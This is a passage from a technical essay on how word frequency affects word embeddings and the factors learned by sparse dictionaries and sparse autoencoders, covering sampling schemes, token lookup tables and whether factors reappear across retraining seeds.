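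The effect is large enough to change conclusions about meaning. In another experiment, Valentini and colleagues kept the text in order but removed sentences containing *he* until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. The count of *she* stayed above 3 million. They then used a common measure of gender bias, subtracting each word's similarity to *he* from its similarity to *she*. In the GloVe vectors, frequent words moved towards *she* and rare words towards *he*. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* could seem more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* more male than *wrestler*. A factor whose top words seem to share a theme could have the same distortion.

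These results make it more likely that Axis 57, which came from skip-gram vectors, reflects frequency, though they don't rule out grammar.

### How training produces the effect

Skip-gram adjusts a word's vector each time the word occurs in the text. The adjustment raises the vector's dot product with the vectors of neighbouring words and lowers its dot product with the vectors of a few words drawn at random. A word that occurs a million times therefore gets 10,000 times as many adjustments as a word that occurs 100 times. Many implementations skip some occurrences of very common words, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

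Valentini and colleagues tracked skip-gram vectors after each pass through the shuffled text. They suggest that the vectors of rare words were still relatively similar to one another after the first pass because they had probably moved very little from their random starting points. This explanation seems incomplete, because random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But skip-gram's starting vectors are very short, so a few early adjustments in a common direction could make them similar. As training continued, frequency became more prominent, and by the last pass it was the main source of variation.

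Frequent words end up alike for a different reason. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions and data, skip-gram's ideal score for a word w and a neighbour c is

log [P(c | w) / P(c)] − log k

where P(c | w) is the probability of finding c next to w, P(c) is its overall probability, and k is the number of random words per real neighbour. In shuffled text, c is no more likely next to one word than next to another, so the first term is zero. With k = 5, the ideal score is about −1.6 for every pair. All words then have the same targets, and one vector would suit them all. Frequent words have enough data to get close to it.

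Rare words occur too few times for chance to average out. Suppose each occurrence supplies 20 neighbours. A word with 100 occurrences then has 2,000 neighbours, and a neighbour that makes up 10 in every million words should appear among them 0.02 times on average. If it appears once by chance, the pair looks 50 times as closely associated as it should. A word with a million occurrences has 20 million neighbours, and the same neighbour should appear about 200 times, give or take 14. In shuffled text, the vectors of rare words therefore scatter, since each word has different chance neighbours. The VOID experiment with CBOW fits this account, since the vectors of VOID's rarest copies had unrelated directions.

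Even this can't be the whole explanation. If k is 1 and training draws the random words in proportion to their frequency, the ideal score in shuffled text is zero, and the words no longer need a shared vector. Valentini and colleagues tested that setting, and similarity still depended on frequency.

GloVe goes through its table of co-occurrence counts instead of the text. For each pair in the table, it adjusts two vectors and two intercepts so that

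w · c + b_w + b_c ≈ log X

where w and c are the vectors, b_w and b_c the intercepts, and X the count. The number of adjustments per pass now depends on how many different neighbours a word has. A word with 100 occurrences might have 1,000 different neighbours, while a word with a million occurrences can't have more than the whole vocabulary. With 200,000 words in the vocabulary, the gap is at most 200-fold, compared with 10,000-fold for skip-gram. But GloVe also gives low counts less weight. With the usual settings, a count of 1 has about 3 per cent of the weight of a count of 100, so the adjustments for rare words tend to be weaker as well as fewer.

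The intercepts should remove frequency from GloVe's vectors when the text is shuffled. The expected count for a pair is then proportional to the product of the two words' frequencies, so its logarithm is a sum that the two intercepts can fit without the vectors. But GloVe's table leaves out pairs that never occur together, which may make this fit fail.

In a shuffled text of 1.2 billion words with 20 neighbours per occurrence, two words with a million occurrences each should occur together about 17,000 times, a base-10 logarithm of 4.2. When one of them has only 100 occurrences, the recorded counts have an average logarithm of about 0.3. Intercepts that fit both figures must predict 2 × 0.3 − 4.2 = −3.6 for two words with 100 occurrences each. But the table only includes pairs that occur at least once, so the recorded logarithm is at least 0. The vectors have to make up part of the 3.6 difference,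 by an amount that depends only on frequency.

This resembles the four-item example because a simple model can't fit a curved relation, so an extra dimension captures what is left over. It would also help explain why GloVe gives similar vectors to words of similar frequency. Valentini and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their pass-by-pass evidence is only for skip-gram. We can therefore be more confident that GloVe vectors contain frequency than about why they do.

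### Finding the frequency direction in a set of vectors

One simple way to check a suspected frequency factor is to look for frequency directly in the vectors. This involves rescaling the vectors to length 1, averaging those of a few thousand common words and those of equally many rare words, and subtracting the rare average from the common one to get a direction that runs from rare to common. The cosine similarity between this direction and each factor shows which factors are closest to it. In 300 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero. Frequency may follow a curve through the vector space, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison for several pairs of neighbouring frequency bands.

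Using only nouns for both averages makes the direction less likely to reflect grammar. Someone who can retrain the vectors can do better with the method of Wilson and Schakel, which involves splitting several dozen words into a common copy and a rare copy, training new vectors, and averaging the differences between the copies. The result reflects frequency with contexts held constant. The dictionary must then also come from the new vectors, because each training run can rotate the whole space. For the same reason, a frequency direction from vectors trained on shuffled Wikipedia can't be compared with a factor from Stanford's GloVe vectors.

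A close match means the vectors already contained the difference the factor describes, though the sampling used to train the dictionary may have strengthened it.

### Vectors inside language models

A language model gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, and frequency affects these vectors differently. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT using pairs of sentences that contain the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. More frequent words had lower cosine similarity between their two vectors. This was true for both kinds of pair, and it remained true after the researchers controlled for the word's number of dictionary senses.

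They then chose the similarity threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged that 54 per cent had the same meaning, but only 25 per cent passed the threshold. A second dataset, with human similarity ratings, showed the same tendency for pairs of different words.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that frequent words occupy larger regions of the space. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contained all ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated with the logarithm of word frequency at 0.62. Some of this correlation arises because frequent words have more senses. Among the words in the sentence pairs, frequency alone explained 48 per cent of the variation in radius and the number of senses alone explained 45 per cent, but together they explained only 58 per cent.

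The effect on similarity is therefore the reverse of the one in shuffled text, where frequent words had unusually similar vectors. An SAE trained on vectors like BERT's might describe a rare word's tight cluster with one factor but need several for a common word. That could produce factors for individual rare words without producing one for rarity in general.

The number of updates each vector receives may matter here too. A language model looks up its input vectors in a table with one vector per token, so a token's vector is used as input only when the token occurs. Models such as BERT also use this table to score possible outputs. In these models, each training prediction also adjusts the vectors of other tokens, so the vectors of rare tokens still move from their initial values.

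BERT dates from 2018, and these effects may differ in size or direction in a current model. *Latent Terms* reports Zipf-like densities for SAE factors, but these don't show where rare and common tokens lie, so they can't establish whether the same effects occur. Measuring the spread of rare and common tokens in the layer where the SAE was trained requires only a sample of text, with no retraining.

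## What sampling words by frequency does to the factors

Word frequency can also affect the factors through how the dictionary is trained. Zhang and colleagues sampled common words far more often than rare ones, and suspected that this had produced some of their unclear factors. We can work out how such sampling changes the training, but it is harder to establish whether it produced those particular factors.

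### The weighted objective

Each round of training draws 100 words and adjusts the factors to reduce the error on those words. If p_i is the probability of drawing word i, the average adjustment lowers the weighted sum

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N

Here N is the size of the vocabulary, and L_i is the lowest loss for word i with the current dictionary, where the loss is half the squared error plus the activation penalty. (The adjustment uses only the squared error. This is enough because the activations are already at their best values, so a tiny change in them wouldn't affect the loss.) A word with twice the probability counts twice as much, so the sampling rule determines how much each word's errors matter.

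Suppose one spare factor has to represent two words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, with no activation penalty. If training draws one word 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the average squared error is 0.4 when the factor points at the more common word, 0.5 when it points halfway between the two, and 0.6 when it points at the rarer word. Minimising the error therefore devotes the whole factor to the more common word, even though the difference in frequency is modest.

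Sampling words by frequency can change a word's activations only by changing the factors. For a given dictionary of factors, those activations depend only on the word's own vector.

Zhang and colleagues also scaled each adjustment by an estimate of the curvature of the error. This should give rarely active factors larger adjustments, so they may be learned faster than one would expect from the number of draws. The scaling doesn't change the weights in the objective.

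### Twenty million draws

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words and follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. The relative frequencies 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 12.09, so the most common word has a probability of 1/12.09, or about 8.3 per cent. In 20 million draws, it comes up about 1.65 million times. The rarest word is 100,000 times less likely and comes up about 17 times.

The table compares this with two other rules. Under square-root sampling, a word's probability is proportional to the square root of its frequency.

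| Sampling rule | Draws of the most common word | Draws of the rarest word | Share of draws for the top 100 words | Share for the rarest 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to frequency | 1,650,000 | 17 | 43% | 19% |
| Square root of frequency | 31,700 | 100 | 3% | 69% |
| Uniform | 200 | 200 | 0.1% | 90% |

When words are sampled in proportion to their frequency, a typical batch of 100 draws includes the most common word about eight times. Only about 19 draws come from the rarest 90,000 words, so any given rare word may not appear for thousands of batches.

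The actual vocabulary was probably much larger. In an idealised vocabulary of 1.9 million words, the rarest words are expected to be sampled less than once, and about 450,000 words, nearly a quarter, are never sampled. After training, these words still receive activations, but only from factors fitted to other words.

### From unequal draws to frequency factors

Because of the activation penalty, training can reduce the loss by dedicating a factor to a very common word. Word vectors in the 2019 experiment have an average length of 7.2. With λ at 0.5, the loss for a vector of that length is 6.7 when four perpendicular factors contribute equally, and about 3.5 when a single factor points exactly at the word. This reduction of 3.2 is the same for any word of that length, but proportional sampling gives it 100,000 times as much weight for the most common word as for the rarest.

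Rare words have enough weight to shape the factors only as a group. In the example, 1,000 words around rank 50,000 have the same combined weight as the single word at rank 50. To be as useful as a factor dedicated to that common word, a factor for the rare words would have to lower the loss on each of them by as much as the dedicated factor lowers it on the common word. This favours factors that point along whatever many rare words have in common.

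Rare words that activate the same factor might have a meaning in common, such as being surnames. But the experiments with shuffled text showed that word vectors also shift in shared directions as frequency changes, so the words might have only their rarity in common. A factor for rarity would be active on many unrelated rare words, like the rare-word factor that Zhang and colleagues described.

Only the weights and the savings follow from the mathematics. It is an inference that 1,000 factors are few enough for words to compete in this way, and also that rare words end up sharing factors without a meaning. The explanation is also less convincing for common words. A factor for *the* alone would be easy to name, so it wouldn't count as unclear. For a factor to be unclear, several common words would have to share it, perhaps because their vectors are similar.

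Two checks on an existing dictionary are cheap:

- The average reconstruction error in each frequency band should fall as frequency rises. Noise in the vectors of rare words could produce the same pattern, however, so a dictionary trained with uniform sampling is a useful comparison.
- A factor dedicated to one word should have a cosine similarity near 1 with that word's vector. Zhang and colleagues give the nearest word for 12 named factors, and the similarities range from 0.56 (*dowager*, for the "female" factor) to 0.80. None of these factors is a copy of a single word, but the unnamed factors might be different.

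### Token features in sparse autoencoders

An SAE usually trains on vectors from running text, so common words dominate its training even if no one chose to sample by frequency. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which averages the error over token positions with equal weight. If *the* fills 5 per cent of the positions, it gets 5 per cent of the weight. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) shows that an average over positions exactly equals an average over distinct words weighted by frequency, assuming every occurrence of a word has the same vector. That assumption is true of GloVe but only roughly true of a language model.

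The closest evidence that sampling words by frequency affects the factors comes from Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*. They argued that many features in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, mainly reconstruct common tokens. Some short sequences of tokens were more than a million times as common in the training text as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. A language model's vector at each position also depends strongly on the last few tokens, so an SAE can remove much of its error by memorising common tokens and pairs.

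Researchers gave the model one token at a time, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and recorded which features responded. In layer 8, 76 per cent of the features responded to at least one token. The researchers used these responses to predict which tokens activate each feature. The top prediction was right for 39 per cent of the responsive features, and at least one prediction was right for 66 per cent. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs.

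Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens in all three plotted layers, and common tokens needed fewer active features. The most common tokens had their own features, while less common tokens shared features with tokens of similar meaning. We would expect these results from the weighted objective.

Dooms and Wilhelm didn't vary the sampling. They call the link to token frequency a hypothesis, and the model might instead represent common tokens in a way that is easier to reconstruct. Their results also concern a different problem from the 2019 paper's. A feature for *told* or *example* may be uninteresting, but its meaning is obvious. If rare tokens share a feature because they have similar meanings, that feature should have a clear theme too.

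Of the first 21 features in the layer 8 SAE, they labelled more than half as single tokens or simple groups of tokens, such as "weeks/months/years", and were unsure about only two. The sample is small, but it suggests that token features and unclear features are largely separate groups.

### Which tokens get their own features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that the most common tokens were not the likeliest to have their own features, although they should be if the weighted objective were the whole explanation. They looked for features in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants, and compared the frequency ranks of those items.

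| Frequency rank of the token | Share of GPT-2's vocabulary | Share of single-token features | Share of other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 18% | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000 | 80% | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Cho and colleagues found that tokens of medium frequency had the most features for their number, at about 3.7 times their share of the vocabulary. The most common tokens had 2.9 times their share, and the rarest had about a third of theirs. They rejected both an equal allocation of features over the vocabulary and one proportional to frequency. Rare tokens are therefore less likely to have their own features, as the weighted objective predicts, but the number of features per token doesn't keep rising with frequency.

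Cho and colleagues suggest that the model relies on context for very common function words, so a single feature may not describe them well. This matters less in GloVe, where *the* has only one vector. The weighted objective might therefore predict the factors of a GloVe dictionary better than those of an SAE, though neither paper tests this.

The two papers also differ widely on how common token features are. In layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm labelled more than half of their sample as simple token features, while Cho and colleagues counted only one in the whole RES-JB layer. Cho and colleagues use a much stricter definition. Among other things, the second-strongest activation in a feature's top examples must be at least 30 per cent below the strongest. A feature that responded about equally to *recipe* and *recipes* would fail, although Dooms and Wilhelm list such a feature as a single-token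 one. The 35 to 45 per cent estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a token feature.

Newer models show a related pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its top 30 tokens. These tokens supplied more than half of the activation for 30 to 78 per cent of the features examined, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The features examined were top-ranked candidates rather than a random sample, and the few tokens a feature depends on need not be common.

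### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm proposed a remedy that leaves the training text unchanged. They added a table with one learned vector per token, so that the reconstruction becomes

offset + sum of active features + table entry for the current token

Each entry starts as the vector the model produces for the token without any preceding text, so the features mainly have to describe how context changes that vector.

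At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs with the table had about 25 per cent fewer active features. They matched the final quality of an ordinary SAE 6 to 10 times faster, although the table made a given amount of training take 3 to 5 per cent longer. Fewer than 5 per cent of their features responded strongly to any single token. In the larger model Pythia-1.4B, replacing the vectors in layer 12 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 4.5 per cent with the table and 7.6 per cent without it. The table also helped in both later layers tested, although the SAEs for those layers had trained on only 70 million tokens.

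They then scored 20 features from each of five SAEs by hand for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Complexity ranges from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep meaning), and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions).

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
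| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

(A top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.)

The table raised complexity in both comparisons, but its effect on consistency was mixed. RES-JB has no table and still scored 2.5 for complexity, so the differences between ordinary SAEs are nearly as large as the apparent effect of the table. By mistake, one standard SAE in the reconstruction comparison had a table that never updated from its starting values. If Dooms and Wilhelm scored this SAE, the starting values alone were enough to raise its complexity. They treat the scores as preliminary.

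Consistency is the more relevant score for unclear factors, and it shows little sign of a general improvement. Among the first 25 features of a top-k SAE with the table, two could not be identified and four more had only weak activations. The table seems to remove simple token features but not the unclear ones.

The table doesn't remove the effect of frequency either, because an entry learns only when its token occurs. Dooms and Wilhelm raised the table's learning rate to as much as 100 times the features' rate, and attributed the benefit partly to uneven token frequencies. They suggested adjusting each token's rate by its frequency but did not try it.

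The remedy also can't carry over directly to GloVe, because GloVe has one vector per word. The table could store every vector exactly, leaving nothing for the factors to describe.

### A frequency axis without frequency sampling

A frequency factor can appear even when words are not sampled by frequency, at least with independent component analysis. Oyama and colleagues found Axis 57 with this method, which gives every word type equal weight.

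Sampling words by frequency could still create additional frequency factors or strengthen existing ones. Words also don't compete for factors in independent component analysis the way they do in the 2019 dictionary.

Oyama and colleagues note that this method may take too long on a large vocabulary, and suggest computing the axes from a subsample and then applying them to the remaining words. Drawing the subsample evenly from the list of word types avoids the frequency weighting that sampling from running text would bring back.

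### Weighting by type or by token

Repeated draws of a fixed word vector add no information, which is a good argument for weighting all words equally. The vector for *the* is the same 300 numbers on each of its 1.65 million draws. Proportional sampling also gives 43 per cent of the weight to 100 words, most of them function words, which is a strange way to study how a vocabulary of 100,000 words divides into meanings. If the aim is to describe the vocabulary, each distinct word should probably count once.

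However, the vectors of rare words are noisy, and uniform sampling gives 90 per cent of the weight to the rarest 90,000 words in the example. In a vocabulary of 1.9 million, many of the rare entries are probably misspellings, codes and obscure names. A dictionary trained with uniform sampling might use many factors to fit the noise in their vectors, which could increase the number of unclear factors.

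Weighting by token makes more sense for a language model, because more occurrences of a word provide more information about how context changes its vector. The SAE also has to work on running text, where errors on common tokens affect far more of the model's predictions. But an SAE trained this way may learn little about rare subjects.

Square-root sampling is a reasonable compromise, as is uniform sampling over words that meet a minimum count. It is also possible to weight examples by how badly the dictionary describes them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compares the ordinary average loss with a "tilted" loss for data that contain one common cluster and one rare cluster. The tilted loss is

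(1/τ) log(e^(τL₁) + e^(τL₂) + … )

where a larger τ puts more emphasis on the worst-described examples. With τ at 1, an example with a loss of 7 has about 7.4 times the influence of one with a loss of 5. This can help a rare meaning that the dictionary has neglected, but it gives noisy vectors more influence too.

Even when every word is drawn equally often, words with longer vectors can have more influence on the factors. If two vectors have the same percentage error and one is twice as long, its squared error is four times as large. Where frequent words have longer vectors, as in the CBOW experiment by Wilson and Schakel, uniform sampling still favours them. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 removes this difference.

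### How Yun and colleagues weighted their words

When Yun and colleagues applied the 2019 method to BERT, they took word vectors from text in batches of 200, so common words such as *the* came up more often than rare ones. They then gave common words less weight when updating the dictionary, so that every word in the vocabulary would contribute equally.

Each word's error is multiplied by 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so its squared error is multiplied by 1/f. Words are sampled in proportion to f, so the frequency cancels out and every word type has the same expected influence.

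The printed formula doesn't quite do this. It places the table of weights Ω between the dictionary and the activations, as ΦΩA, but the sizes don't match because Ω has one row per word vector and Φ has one column per factor. Applying the weights to the errors, as (X − ΦA)Ω, would give the result that Yun and colleagues describe. The printed version is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the method should check which formula the code uses.

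Even when weighting gives every word the same expected influence, chance affects rare words more than it would under uniform sampling. With 20 million draws from the 100,000-word vocabulary, the rarest word would come up about 17 times, and each draw would count about 12 times as much as a uniform draw. Its total influence would match that of the expected 200 uniform draws on average, but the number of draws would typically vary by about 25 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under uniform sampling. A few heavily weighted draws can also move a factor abruptly.

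For BERT, the weighting equalises the influence of different words while keeping many occurrences of each common word. The dictionary can therefore still learn a common word's different senses, which is an advantage over drawing one vector per word type. Yun and colleagues don't compare this dictionary with an unweighted one, so their results don't show whether the weighting reduced the number of unclear factors.

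### An experiment to separate the causes

We can find out where frequency factors come from by varying the text and the sampling rule independently. We train one set of word vectors on ordinary text and another on the same text with all its words shuffled. For each set, we train some dictionaries by sampling words in proportion to their frequency and others by sampling words uniformly, then count the frequency factors in each of the four combinations.

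Apart from how words are sampled, the dictionaries should have the same vocabulary, number of factors and number of draws. The vectors should all have length 1, and λ should be set so that the average number of active factors is similar in each dictionary. Zhang and colleagues also used word frequency when naming and grouping factors, so the count of frequency factors should not depend on either step. A suitable measure is the rank correlation between a factor's activation and word frequency, divided by the maximum possible for that factor's density, with the same threshold throughout.

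Training five dictionaries for each combination, each from a different random start, would show how much the count varies by chance. The 20 dictionaries would take 40 to 60 hours at the speed of the 2019 experiment, plus the time to train the two sets of vectors.

The table gives the most likely explanation for several possible results.

| Ordinary text, proportional | Ordinary text, uniform | Shuffled text, proportional | Shuffled text, uniform | Most likely explanation |
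|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Many | Many | The training of the word vectors |
| Many | Few | Many | Few | Proportional sampling |
| Many | Many | Few | Few | Meaning or grammar that goes with frequency |
| Many | Few | Few | Few | Proportional sampling together with meaning or grammar |
| Few | Few | Few | Few | Something specific to the 2019 vectors or settings |

The evidence from Axis 57 and shuffled text suggests that at least a few frequency factors will appear even with uniform sampling, so the main question is how many more appear with proportional sampling.

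If proportional sampling increases the number of frequency factors, the reason will still be unclear, because even the vectors from shuffled text contain word frequency. The sampling might create these factors by itself, or it might only make the dictionary give more weight to a difference that the vectors already contain.

The baseline from the correlation test, which refits the factors with shuffled word counts, can separate these possibilities. If the new factors correlate with the shuffled counts, sampling alone can create frequency factors. If they still correlate with the true counts, the difference was already in the vectors. This test requires no new word vectors, so it is a good one to run first.

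Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, made a comparison similar to the sampling half of this experiment. They trained SAEs on vectors from three language models, selecting the same number of vectors either at random or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already selected. Random selection preserves the uneven mix of vectors in running text, while farthest-point sampling covers the space more evenly.

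SAEs trained on the random selection generally reconstructed the model's vectors better, but those trained on the more varied selection had higher automatic label scores in 79 per cent of the comparisons. Some of these gains were small. For one type of SAE trained on 25 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the average score rose from 0.704 to 0.718.

This result fits the idea that overrepresented vectors make factors harder to label, but farthest-point sampling changes more than frequency. It also tends to pick long vectors, and in the smallest selection from Gemma-2-2B it raised the average length by about 29 per cent. The higher scores could come from this increase in length. The average label score can also improve while the number of unclear factors stays the same.

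Ghosh and colleagues varied which vectors they selected but did not shuffle the text. Valentini and colleagues shuffled the text but did not train dictionaries on the resulting vectors. Neither experiment can therefore show how much of the frequency effect in a dictionary comes from sampling.

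## Retraining to see whether the factor comes back

Dictionary training starts from random directions, so two runs on the same vectors can end with different factors. We can retrain the dictionary from other random starts (seeds) and look for the unclear factor each time. If it appears in only one run, the random start must have played a part, because the runs shared the same vectors and sampling rule.

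### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 factors each on vectors from Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed. Only 42 per cent of the factors in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. The share was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 factors trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

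The order of factors in a dictionary is arbitrary, so factor 59 in one run doesn't correspond to factor 59 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired factors across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. An SAE has two directions per factor, one for detecting it in a vector and one for adding it to the reconstruction, so they computed a pairing for each. They counted a factor as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

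Even with nine SAEs to compare, about 35 per cent of the factors in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and when more factors could be active at once, and higher with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a dictionary of only 15 factors, for which five runs matched at an average rate of 93.3 per cent.

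Factors found in more runs had better label scores on average, but a factor with a clear label can still fail to reappear in another run. One of Paulo and Belrose's factors responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The factor matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words.

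Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the vectors, rather than a list of the features a model really uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Position*. They chose the settings that made each type of SAE most consistent, and the best type reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on Pythia-160M. About 83 per cent of its matched pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. These SAEs were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, which probably helped. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how alike the descriptions of matched factors were. Pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, so similar directions usually have similar meanings.

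Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's factors have settled. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million vectors. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of factors that met Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2 per cent with 5 million vectors to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet even the smallest sample gave reconstructions close to those from the 500-million-vector SAE. A factor that fails to come back may therefore just need longer training.

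### Retraining a dictionary of word vectors

There is much less evidence for word vectors. Arora and colleagues reran their sparse coding from different random starts and found that a large fraction of the factors in one run had a very close counterpart in the other. When they merged the two dictionaries and dropped the duplicates, they had about as many factors as before, so they settled on roughly 2,000. They don't mention whether the 100 or so meaningless factors came back.

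Zhang and colleagues' paragraph on "reliability" covers whether a factor is active on the right words, such as *queen* but not *king*. They don't report retraining the factors on the same vectors. Their factors were qualitatively similar across four embedding methods, so the clear ones would probably reappear with a different seed, but we can't say that about the unclear ones.

A dictionary like the 2019 one could be more stable between runs than an SAE, or much less stable. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that SAEs vary between runs partly because a fixed calculation gives poor activations. They instead searched for each vector's activations with FISTA, the solver used in the 2019 experiment. They also re-estimated the active factors' strengths without the sparsity penalty, and discouraged similar factors from being active together. Across four language and image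 models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, about 18 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE. But when they used FISTA without the two additions on Pythia-160M, the similarity was only 0.29 and most of the factors were never active.

Testing a particular factor takes four steps:

1. Train at least ten more dictionaries with the same settings and different seeds. At the speed of the 2019 experiment, this takes 20 to 30 hours.
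2. In each new dictionary, find the factor with the highest cosine similarity to the one in question.
3. Compute the reappearance rate, which is the share of runs where that similarity is at least 0.7.
4. Do the same for the clear factors in the original dictionary, since a rate of 60 per cent means little until we know what is normal.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a factor comes back. A factor that comes back in 26 per cent of runs in the long run would still be missing from all ten about one time in twenty.

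The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also follows. Chance matches are unlikely in 300 dimensions, where the closest of 1,000 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.19. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two factors the same, because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. It helps to repeat the count at 0.9 and to correlate the two factors' activations over the whole vocabulary. Some researchers ignore the sign of the similarity, which makes sense for the two-ended axes of independent component analysis but not for factors with only positive activations, where opposite directions would be active on different words.

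### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The largest experiment of this kind is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 factors and 64 active per token. For every factor in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a factor with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. Several factors could match the same factor in another SAE, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same result.

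The average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent, but few factors were near the average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a factor stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. Roughly half the factors were stable and just under a tenth were unstable.

Stable factors were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Among factors whose automatic description scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of unstable factors and 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of descriptions of unstable factors and 32.0 per cent of those of stable ones. Typical unstable factors responded to words beginning with *Tor* or *Tro*, while typical stable ones responded to expressions such as *so as to* and *no longer*. After seeing 100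 labelled examples, GPT-5 could classify factors as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

The densities don't show that factors for rare words are unstable, because the experiment didn't measure word frequency and a factor can have a low density without responding to rare words. A factor for *so as to*, for example, would have a low density although all three words are very common.

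In the masking test described earlier, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of factors, with four times as many unstable factors as stable ones. Based on average densities, the unstable sets were active about 1.6 times as often in total (4 × 0.18 against 0.44), so the lower density of unstable factors doesn't bias the comparison against them. Switching them off still had much less effect on both GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction. These results are averages over random sets, so an individual unstable factor could still be important.

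The type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the vectors' variation that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Active factors per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activation | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

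The SAEs with a penalty on activation had almost no unstable factors, though they reconstructed the vectors less well. The 2019 dictionary has the same kind of penalty, which is weak evidence that its factors are stable too. More training reduced the share of unstable factors in top-k SAEs, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the factors still had good label scores, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable factors fell sharply. Retraining can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in label scores.

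### Different axes for the same plane

A factor that doesn't come back after retraining may still describe something real. Suppose some of the word vectors lie in a plane and are spread evenly over all its directions. Three factors pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild each of these vectors using at most two factors and no negative activations. Three factors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. One training run might learn the first set and another run the second.

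The vector (3, 1.73) points at 30 degrees. Run A reconstructs it with an activation of 4 on the factor at 0 degrees and 2 on the factor at 120 degrees. Run B uses 4 on the factor at 60 degrees and 2 on the factor at 300 degrees. Both reconstructions are exact and have a total activation of 6, so they have the same training loss.

Each factor in run A is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in run B, a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, none of the three factors comes back, even though the factors from both runs span the same plane. These factors could easily look unclear to a reader, since their top words are just those near an arbitrary direction.

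The choice is no longer arbitrary when the word vectors cluster around particular directions. If most of them pointed at about 0, 120 or 240 degrees, the penalty would push both runs towards run A's factors, because a vector of length 2 at 0 degrees needs a total activation of 2 in run A but 4 in run B. Run A's factors would then be stable across runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Comparing groups of equal size, they estimated that the unstable factors effectively occupy about 500 of the model's 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 620. The subspaces that best fitted one run's unstable factors also closely fitted those of other runs. However, a 500-dimensional subspace is much larger than a plane, and contains 65 per cent of the squared length of even a random direction. We can therefore infer much less about any particular factor from this result than from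 the example.

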